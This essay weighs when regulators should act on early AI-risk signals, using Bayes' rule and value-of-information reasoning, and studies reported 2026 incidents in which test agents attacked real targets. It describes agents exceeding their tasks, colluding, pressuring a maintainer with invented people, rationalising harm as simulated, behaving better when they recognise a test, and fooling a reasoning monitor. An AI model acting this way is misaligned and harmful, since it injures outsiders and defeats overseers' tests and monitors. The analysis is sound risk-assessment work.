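# When to act on early signs of AI risk and when to wait for better evidence

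## What it means to act too early or too late on AI risk

The people who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often see signs of danger before they can tell whether the danger is real. They can act at once, wait until they know more, or do something in between, and any of these can turn out to be a mistake. Regulators of drugs and chemicals have long faced the same problem. It is harder with AI, mostly because the systems change faster than researchers can study them or legislators can write rules for them.

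Suppose an AI developer tells a regulator that its newest model broke out of a sealed-off computer during a safety test and attacked another machine. The company plans to release the model in six weeks, and nobody knows whether it would do the same while working for a customer. This case is invented but plausible. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

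What the regulator has is a signal, meaning an observation that makes a risk more or less likely without settling whether it is real.

### The four outcomes

Suppose for now that the regulator can only block the release or allow it. The danger is either real or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The model would attack in ordinary use | The model would not |
|---|---|---|
| Block the release | The regulator prevents harm, provided the order works | False alarm: money and benefits lost for nothing, and perhaps a bad rule left behind |
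| Let it go ahead | Missed warning: people suffer harm that the regulator could have prevented | Customers get the model and come to no harm from it |

A false alarm is a warning about a risk that turns out not to be real, or to be far smaller than people feared. Acting on one means spending money on tests, lawyers and staff. It can also keep a model from people who would have benefited from it, such as a security team that would have used it to find holes in its own software. The longest-lasting harm is often the rule made in response, because officials and companies organise their work around it and then have reasons to keep it.

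Acting early can also fail when the risk is real, because a rule may rely on a measure that goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points to rules that base a developer's required precautions on the computing power used to train its model. Developers have since found ways to improve a model after training by using more computing power while it answers questions. A threshold based on training compute can miss those gains.

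A missed warning is a sign of a real risk that somebody had in time but did not act on. The harm tends to fall on different people from those harmed by acting too early. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread across many people. The developer in the example will complain about a blocked release that same afternoon, but the future victims of an attack won't complain because they don't know they will be harmed. There can also be pressure to delay a product, since an official who allows a disaster may lose their job, while nobody can name the people whom the delayed product would have helped.

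Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether the regulator was right to act. If it blocks the model and no attack follows, the order may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and outsiders can't tell which.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, reviews the science on the most capable AI systems and makes no policy recommendations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call the regulator's problem the "evidence dilemma". They write that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", whereas "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable". The first edition (2025) already contained the idea, with the milder worry that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary".

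*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the phrase from the first edition of the Safety Report, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, also uses it. These uses provide less independent confirmation than they seem to, because the California report built directly on the first edition and Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

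The UN panel also leaves out the harm of acting too early. It says only that policymakers need evidence to decide, and that by the time they have it, it may be too late. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", arguing that they lose influence over the outcome the longer AI advances without shared rules (UN News, 2026). That is a reason to start on something soon, but it doesn't help a regulator choose what to start on or estimate how much harm a wrong choice would do.

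Timing is harder to get right with AI than with other technologies, partly because AI is advancing so quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Major laws usually take years. If that trend held, the tasks would grow to between 11 and 64 times their original length in the two years that a fairly quick law might need. Even the people who summarise the evidence have trouble keeping up. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say they had to publish an interim update to the 2025 edition of their report. They add that effects on society take longer to measure than test scores, because people need time to work the tools into their jobs and researchers then need time to collect data.

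AI developers hold much of the existing evidence. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Even a regulator who obtained all of it might not be able to use it. The UN panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

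Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. In one study they cite, language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models, so anyone looking only at the benchmarks would have missed the change.

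Models seem to behave worse in safety tests than in real use in some cases and better in others, and the direction matters to the regulator. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. On that evidence, the regulator's alarming test result may overstate the danger.

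In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave an Anthropic model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one task that peralice had picked as the most telling. But it suggests that a reassuring test result may make a model look better behaved than it is.

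The two findings may be compatible. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change in behaviour when they told models only that they were being evaluated, but a large change when they told them what the evaluation was for. Behaviour improved if the stated purpose was correct and worsened if it was not. The line that peralice added also revealed something about the purpose. If that is the explanation, no fixed adjustment to a test result will predict behaviour in use, because the correction depends on how each model interprets each test.

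### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described an older version of this problem, for technology in general, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but by the time people can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

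Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Everybody can now see the harm, but change is hard because so many other technologies have grown up around the car.

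A regulator who waits learns more about a technology, but the technology gets harder to change in the meantime. With AI, this starts early. More than a billion people already use conversational AI every week, by the UN panel's count. A developer can also lose control of a model in a single day by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

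Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless at the early stage, so he advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, because somebody has to pay for the monitoring and for the alternatives kept in reserve. How much to pay depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes are, which requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had hoped to avoid. The objection seems right, since a regulator who prefers reversible measures still needs at least a rough estimate of the risk. Croy thinks people can make such estimates for most technologies, with varying reliability.

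The historical record is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and finds that industrial democracies managed many dangers well. Often a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with air pollutants from combustion. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers and operators built precautions into equipment and routines. Control usually lagged behind the harm and then caught up, which the article counts as success only where nature was "sufficiently forgiving" and nothing collapsed in the meantime.

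The hard cases in that review include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that description well, though individual AI risks may not. A model that breaks into computers does damage in ways that security engineers have studied for decades, so the regulator in the example knows a good deal about the harm but little about the model.

### Three clocks

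"Too early" and "too late" only mean something relative to a deadline, and there are three lengths of time to keep apart. Let H be the time until the harm could first occur, E the time until evidence good enough to change the decision could arrive, and R the time a response needs between the decision and its taking effect. Waiting for the evidence leaves room to respond only if

E + R < H.

In the regulator's case, H is six weeks, the time until release. If outside experts need four weeks to find out whether the model attacks other machines under realistic conditions, and the regulator can block a release within a week, the total is five weeks and waiting for the experts is reasonable. If the experts need eight weeks, their answer comes two weeks after customers have the model, and the block takes effect a week later. If the regulator has no legal power to block the release and must ask for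 a new law, R is measured in years and the experts' speed hardly matters.

A decision-maker can gain time by preparing early or by limiting a release. Preparedness means having staff, legal powers, tests and plans in place before anyone knows whether they will be needed. It shortens R and often E. A limited release delays H for most of the public. The US government took roughly the second approach in the summer of 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that, at the government's request, OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners" so that there was time to assess what it could do, and launched it publicly on 9 July.

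In practice, the timing is less clear than this. The regulator will rarely know H to the week, so it has to allow for the early end of the range. Some harms have no starting date and build up gradually, so each week of waiting adds to the expected harm and the lost chances to act. For some risks, the only conclusive evidence would be the harm itself, so E is never shorter than H and waiting for proof means accepting the first disaster.

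### Who can do what, and how quickly

Almost nobody is limited to blocking a model or doing nothing, as the regulator was in the table of outcomes. The regulator could ask the company for its test records, have outsiders repeat the test, allow the release to a few customers under supervision, delay it for a month, or ban it. These options differ enormously in how much harm they do if the alarm is false. Asking for the records does almost no harm and might be enough to show whether the alarm is false.

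A government that already has the powers can also impose a restriction, loosen it in stages and withdraw it within weeks. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over fears about their hacking ability. The Commerce Secretary first let trusted security organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Days later the administration lifted the remaining limits, ending what ABC News calls a weeks-long ban (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

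Developers can act even faster, because they see the signal first and can postpone a release or add safeguards without asking anyone. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because of what the models knew about biological and other weapons. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed a risk. But competition holds developers back, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

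Firms that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, can't inspect the model, so they depend on the developer for information about it. But they control their own systems. A bank that hears about the regulator's test result can disconnect the model from its payment network the same day or require staff to approve each of the model's actions, and it can reverse either step just as easily.

A regulator can usually act within days or weeks, but only in ways the law already allows. Legislatures are the slowest of the four, but only they can change the law. They can require developers to report alarming test results, give a regulator the power to delay a release, and pay for experts to repeat the tests. These measures can help with a model due out in six weeks only if the legislature put them in place beforehand.

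## Judging what an early warning shows

How much a warning sign should change anyone's mind depends on how much more often it would appear if the risk were real than if it were not. A regulator learns almost nothing from an alarming test result if harmless models produce it nearly as often as dangerous ones. It is easy to forget to check the harmless models, because a result that a dangerous model would produce already looks like strong evidence.

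### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns those two frequencies into a new probability. It also needs a prior, meaning the probability that the regulator gave to the danger before the signal arrived. Suppose the regulator thought there was a 2% chance that the new model would attack other machines in ordinary use. Suppose too that models with this fault attack something during safety tests in 60% of cases, and that models without it do so in 11%. (All three numbers are made up.) The model then attacks a machine in its test, and the new probability is

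P(real | signal) = (0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.11 × 0.98) ≈ 0.10.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 have the fault, and 12 of those attack in the test. Of the 980 without the fault, about 108 also attack. So about 120 models attack in the test, and 12 of them, or 10%, have the fault. An attack in the test therefore raises the chance that a model has the fault from 2% to 10%, but it is still probably a false alarm. Whether 10% is enough to block a release depends on how much harm an attack would do and how much would be lost by blocking the release.

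Odds are more convenient for a series of signals. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.020. The signal multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.60/0.11, or about 5.5. That gives odds of 0.11, which is again a probability of about 10%. A second independent signal of equal strength multiplies the odds by another 5.5, to 0.61, which is a probability of about 38%.

Two signals are independent here if, once you know whether the danger is real, seeing one doesn't make the other any more likely. If the developer reruns the same test on faulty equipment that guarantees a second alarm, that alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 10%. Ten newspaper articles about one test likewise add no evidence beyond the test itself. Many repeated tests are partly independent. If a second alarm would follow the first in 95% of cases when the danger is real and in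 80% when it isn't, it raises the regulator's probability only from 10% to about 12%.

A clean result is also evidence. If the model had attacked nothing, the probability would have fallen only from 2% to 0.9%, because on these numbers a dangerous model passes the test 40% of the time.

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 0.5% would rise to about 3% after the first signal, while a prior of 20% would rise to about 58%. Two careful people can therefore agree about a test and still disagree about the danger. Ideally the prior would come from a record of similar cases, such as how often earlier models with alarming test results later behaved the same way when customers used them. Hardly any such record exists for AI agents, so the regulator should try several priors and see whether the decision changes.

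### Questions to ask of any AI warning

The regulator should first write down exactly what the signal is supposed to be evidence of, because the same observation can settle one claim but provide little evidence about another. It can then use a few questions to help estimate the two frequencies.

1. Who produced the warning, and what could they see? People with the full records can rule out mistakes that a reader of the summary can't.
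2. What do they gain from it? A warning counts for less if the same people would have issued it whether or not the danger was real. It counts for more if it embarrasses them.
3. Has anyone reproduced it? A repeat by the same team mostly rules out a fluke. A different team with a different set-up can also expose a mistake in the original design.
4. Did the setting resemble real use? If not, the result may be sound but about something else.
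5. What would an innocent explanation predict? Work this out before looking at the rest of the evidence. If the prediction fails, harmless models are less likely to have produced the signal than they seemed, and the warning gets stronger.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a UK government institute all disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools.

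OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark in July. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks.

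The inquiry covered only dates that OpenAI chose, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that any redaction important to the conclusions is noted in the text. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR had not seen them beforehand and did not check them.

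Anthropic discovered its incidents by looking for them. In July it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a model broke into other organisations' systems. By September it had found a fourth case and searched about 481 million transcripts, without finding any others as serious. The four cases involved four models and seven runs. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access.

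In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that reading, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said they were. It now blamed the models' tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and their willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The company could not identify a single root cause, and it signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

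The third disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

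### Counting the signals

The Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents, but it is closer to one piece of evidence than to 700. The agents read the same messages, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments to others, so the attack shows what a crowd of similar agents did once they could talk to each other. For the same reason, the low proportion of agents involved isn't very comforting. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the message board, but most of those active on it at the height of the attack took part.

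The rate of misbehaviour also depends on which runs one counts. TechSpot notes that Anthropic's first three cases covered six of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500). But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in the UK exercise (about one in five). Most of the 141,006 runs probably gave the model neither the reason nor the opportunity to attack outsiders, so the lower rate mainly reflects how rare those conditions were.

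Together, the three disclosures are stronger evidence than any one alone, because different organisations ran the tests and the models came from two developers. But they are not fully independent. All involved hacking exercises, and in each disclosure some agents had no permitted way to succeed or wrongly believed they had none. If such exercises provoke attacks from models that would behave well elsewhere, they would have done so at all three organisations. One outside partner also built all the tests behind Anthropic's four cases.

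### What the warners gain

Some observers suspected that Anthropic's warning was marketing, since a company that says its model broke into three organisations is also advertising how capable the model is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes its analyst Chirag Mehta's mocking version of the message: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The company may also gain politically if frightened governments write rules that suit the leading AI companies. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises taking the warning seriously, but not using it as cover for entrenching American AI companies.

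This suspicion fits some of what Anthropic published better than it fits the rest. A company seeking publicity might well announce that its model can hack, but it has less reason to replace a flattering explanation with an unflattering one six weeks later, or to add that its tests before release had given no warning.

The outside investigators also had interests. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. METR also says that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it was aware its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in. These concerns would tend to make its findings milder. AISI had designed the exercise that went wrong, which gave it a reason to blame the model, yet its first report listed AISI's own mistakes at length.

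### Faulty tests or faulty models?

The most plausible innocent explanation is that people built the tests badly and the models did what anyone would expect. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos says that the OpenAI breach is more about containment than about an attacker, and that the lessons of Anthropic's disclosure are the same. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argues that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but it is easy enough to set them up to attack.

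Several facts support this view. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told them to stay away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve within the rules. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions never stated which systems the model was allowed to attack.

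But the explanation can also be tested. If the models attacked only because the task looked impossible, they should have behaved when it was solvable. UK AISI reports that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended. And if a model attacked because it mistook its target for part of a simulation, it should have stopped as evidence grew that the target was real.

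Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study. They restarted the incident in a simulation with no internet access, just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

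The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which honest confusion doesn't predict. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence on the cause as relatively indirect.

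The model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section telling it not to, which supports the other side. A plain prohibition, which the original exercise lacked, would probably have prevented most of the attacks, though it is still worrying that some happened despite it.

The set-up doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because different models behaved differently in the same set-up. In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. When Anthropic replicated its Mythos 5 incident, the ranking was similar but the rates were higher, at roughly 80% for Mythos 5 and roughly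 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The newer models may not be safer. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The later Anthropic models suggested this much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to a real target, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which they were.

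So the faulty set-ups explain how the models could attack, but not why Mythos 5 kept going. The innocent explanation fits other models better. Opus 4.7, for example, knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

### What the incidents are evidence of

Mythos 5 will almost certainly attack outsiders in some hacking exercises. AISI and Anthropic each saw it happen for real and reproduced it in simulation. But the regulator needs to know whether a model would do this while working for a customer, and the evidence on that is much weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to hack, though it has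 an interest in saying so.

The significance of these incidents depends largely on how often ordinary use resembles the faulty tests. Customers also give vague instructions, set impossible tasks and grant more access than they meant to. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how agents behave in those conditions outside cybersecurity. The safeguards on released models would help. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

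The eight-model experiment also gives a rough idea of how strong such a signal is. Six of the eight attempted an attack at least once. Suppose all eight would behave acceptably in ordinary use. Then three-quarters of harmless models would attack an outsider at least once in several hundred runs, and even if every dangerous model did so too, the likelihood ratio could be no more than about 1.3. That would raise the regulator's estimate from 2% to less than 3%. Only one of the eight reached an attack rate of 60%, so a rate that high should count for more. Eight models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the regulator should clearly ask how often a model misbehaved as well as whether it ever did. Some signs are too common to be useful. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability, so cheating in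 such a test does little to distinguish one model from another.

Investigators would need more access to get better evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. With that access, they could find out whether a model had learned the behaviour in training, which would be much more directly relevant to what it does for customers.

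### The alarmed reading

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, argues that governments should not wait for such inquiries to finish. Her essay *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) was first published in the New York Times and reprinted in the Oman Observer. By her account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own. She compares the incidents to the intelligence reports American officials received before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and to engineers' warnings about the seals on the Challenger space shuttle. In both cases, she argues, people had the information but failed to put it together in a way that would make anyone act.

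Easterly proposes an AI risks council of senior security officials and technical leaders from the main AI companies that would meet every week. They would review incidents and near misses and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for the signals is. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the scenarios, with the evidence for and against them and the gaps in what is known. The assessment would go to a single White House official with the authority to order more government testing or convene an emergency response. She says none of this needs a new agency or law.

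One of the METR investigators shares her alarm. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

The weakness in Easterly's argument is that all her examples ended in disaster. They show that warnings often come before disasters, which is the first of the two frequencies in Bayes' rule. To learn how much a warning should worry us, we would also need to know how many similar memos and engineers' complaints were not followed by a disaster, and she doesn't say. A council that asks every week for the most dangerous plausible story will get one even when nothing is wrong.

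This objection weakens her analogies more than her proposal. The council would mostly collect and compare signals, which companies are badly placed to do alone because each sees mainly its own incidents. If its assessments actually set out the evidence against each scenario, they could correct for the alarming question that the council starts from. The companies' involvement is a harder problem, because their staff would help judge incidents that their own company or a competitor had caused.

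### When escaping harm is misleading

Easterly also says that the incidents are easy to dismiss because none of them did consequential harm. Psychological research supports this. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, in which only luck prevents a failure. In one experiment, students and people who worked for NASA rated a manager whose space mission had narrowly escaped disaster about as favourably as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and much more favourably than one whose mission had failed.

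Dillon and Tinsley then had people choose between a safer and a riskier course for a simulated spacecraft mission. The study's *Electronic Companion* (2008) shows that everyone saw the same failure data and that one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier course more often, although earlier luck was not a good reason to feel safer.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. These were mostly hypothetical choices about hazards such as hurricanes, so we can only guess that officials and AI developers react the same way. That guess seems fairly safe,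 since some of the people in the original study worked for NASA.

A harmless outcome is a little evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would do serious damage in 30% of incidents like the British one. By Bayes' rule, one incident without damage lowers the probability of danger to about 7%. It should fall further only if something dependable stopped the attack. In the British case, the attack failed mainly because a software maintainer looked carefully at a piece of code, and UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

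### How often early warnings prove false

Easterly's examples leave out the warnings that came to nothing. Hansen and Tickner looked for these in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 health and environmental cases that someone had called overregulation of a minor or nonexistent risk. They accepted four as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the regulation of saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The costs were mostly economic, although the swine flu programme also led to some deaths. They concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings.

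Four of the 88 alleged false alarms in the review, under 5%, passed a strict test. This result is useful because one would expect people who write books about needless scares to pick convincing examples, and most of theirs failed. But a regulator can't use it to estimate how likely the next warning is to be true, because the review covered only alleged false alarms, most of them from just four sources, rather than a sample of all warnings.

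Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later science showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk was absent. About a third of the cases failed this test because the science was still unsettled. Excluding them was fair, since lack of evidence of harm doesn't prove safety, but proof of safety is rare, so the test was hard to pass. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

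Roughly another third failed because the risk was real. A risk counted as real if a hazard existed and people or the environment were exposed to it, regardless of the size of the risk. Acid rain qualified because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, even though the official assessment that Hansen and Tickner cite found no known harm to most forests. Someone who also counts a warning as false when the danger turns out to be far smaller than feared might classify acid rain differently.

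Most of the remaining cases were excluded for other reasons, some because no government had acted on the alarm. The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism was one of these. Excluding it makes sense in a study of overregulation, but it was a false alarm in any ordinary sense.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. With the unsettled third set aside, the real risks and the four accepted false alarms total about 33 cases, which makes the share 12%. Counting the remaining 26 or so cases as false alarms too, which is certainly too many, raises the share to about half. Both figures describe a set of disputed cases compiled mainly by critics of regulation.

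The claim that missed warnings are more common has weaker support. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies consisted entirely of missed warnings, because its editors were looking for them. They also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, which is some evidence for the claim. But nobody drew missed warnings and needless precautions from the same pool of warnings, so we can't compare how common they are.

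These authors' own interests matter too. *More or less precaution?*, the policy chapter in the same European Environment Agency volume, blames much of the opposition to precaution on "vested interests". The people who sorted the 88 cases had helped devise the categories, in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The critics whose examples they rejected also had commitments. A fairer test would give the case files to people from both camps, hide the original verdicts, and see how often they agreed.

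Regulators need to know what share of early warnings prove correct. To find out, somebody would have to list warnings as they arrive, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and check all of them years later. The AI incident reports of 2026 could be the first entries.

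## Calculating what better evidence is worth

After the model's alarming test result, the regulator estimated about a 10% chance that the model was really dangerous. It could decide now whether to allow the release or pay for a better estimate first. The right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and whether the new evidence would arrive in time.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the danger, if it is real and nobody prevents it, does $100 million of damage. Blocking the release until the developer has fixed the model costs $5 million and prevents all the damage. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

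Blocking the release causes a loss of 5 whether or not the danger is real, while never acting causes a loss of 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which averages 10. The regulator should therefore block the release, even though the alarm is probably false.

Write p for the probability that the danger is real, L for the loss and C for the cost of acting. Acting is cheaper on average whenever

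p × L > C, or p > C / L.

Here C / L is 5/100, so the regulator should block the release if the probability of harm is above 5%. This threshold depends only on C and L, so people who disagree about how likely the harm is can still agree on it. If blocking the release prevented only half the damage, the threshold would double to 10%, and a regulator who put the probability at 10% would have no reason to prefer either choice.

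### A perfect answer and an imperfect study

Now suppose somebody could tell the regulator immediately, for free and without error, whether the danger is real. The regulator would pay 5 in the 10% of cases where it is real and nothing otherwise, or 0.5 on average. Without the answer, the best it could manage was 5. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = (lowest expected cost when choosing now) − (expected cost when choosing after learning the truth) = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

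The lecture slides *The value of information* give another way to reach the same number, which is to calculate how much the best available choice is expected to lose compared with hindsight. Here the best choice is to block the release, which is a mistake only if the danger is not real, so the expected loss is 0.90 × 5, or 4.5. No study can be worth more than that. If a laboratory wants to charge the regulator 6 for more tests, the regulator can decline without asking how good the tests are.

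Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study detects 80% of real dangers and clears 90% of false alarms. Out of 1,000 alarms, 100 are real, and the study catches 80 and misses 20. The other 900 are false, and the study wrongly flags 90. If the regulator blocks every model the study flags, it blocks 170 models, for a loss of 850. The 20 missed dangers add a loss of 2,000, which brings the total to 2,850, or 2.85 per alarm. Without the study, the loss is 5 per alarm, so the study is worth 5 − 2.85, or 2.15 per alarm.

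The general formula for the value of a study is

(lowest expected cost without the study) − Σ P(y) × (lowest expected cost given result y),

where the sum runs over every result y that the study could produce. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state the same formula in terms of payoffs instead of costs. They also contain the reason why free and instant evidence never has a negative expected value. A decision-maker can always ignore a result and do what they would have done anyway, so on average they can't end up worse off.

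But evidence is often worth nothing, because no possible result would change the decision. By Bayes' rule, a bad result from this study would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 47%, and a clean one would lower it to 2.4%. The regulator's threshold is 5%, so it would block the release after a bad result and allow it after a clean one. If both results had left the probability above 5%, the regulator would have blocked the release either way, and the study would have been a waste of money however much anyone learned from it. Before paying for a study, it helps to write down what one would do after each possible result, because the study isn't worth buying if the answer is always the same.

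These ideas are more than sixty years old. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Robert Schlaifer measured the value of information in money in 1959. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), he and Howard Raiffa extended this measure to people who dislike risk. Ronald Howard, who set out his own theory in a 1966 paper, asked how much one should be willing to pay a clairvoyant for the answer.

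The measures agree for somebody who simply averages costs, as the regulator does here, but they can conflict for somebody who would pay extra to avoid a large loss. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example of two departments with the same attitude to risk. One department's information produces the larger gain in expected utility, but the other department should pay more for its information. A government choosing between test proposals from several agencies should therefore ask each agency for the highest price it would pay.

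### The cost of waiting

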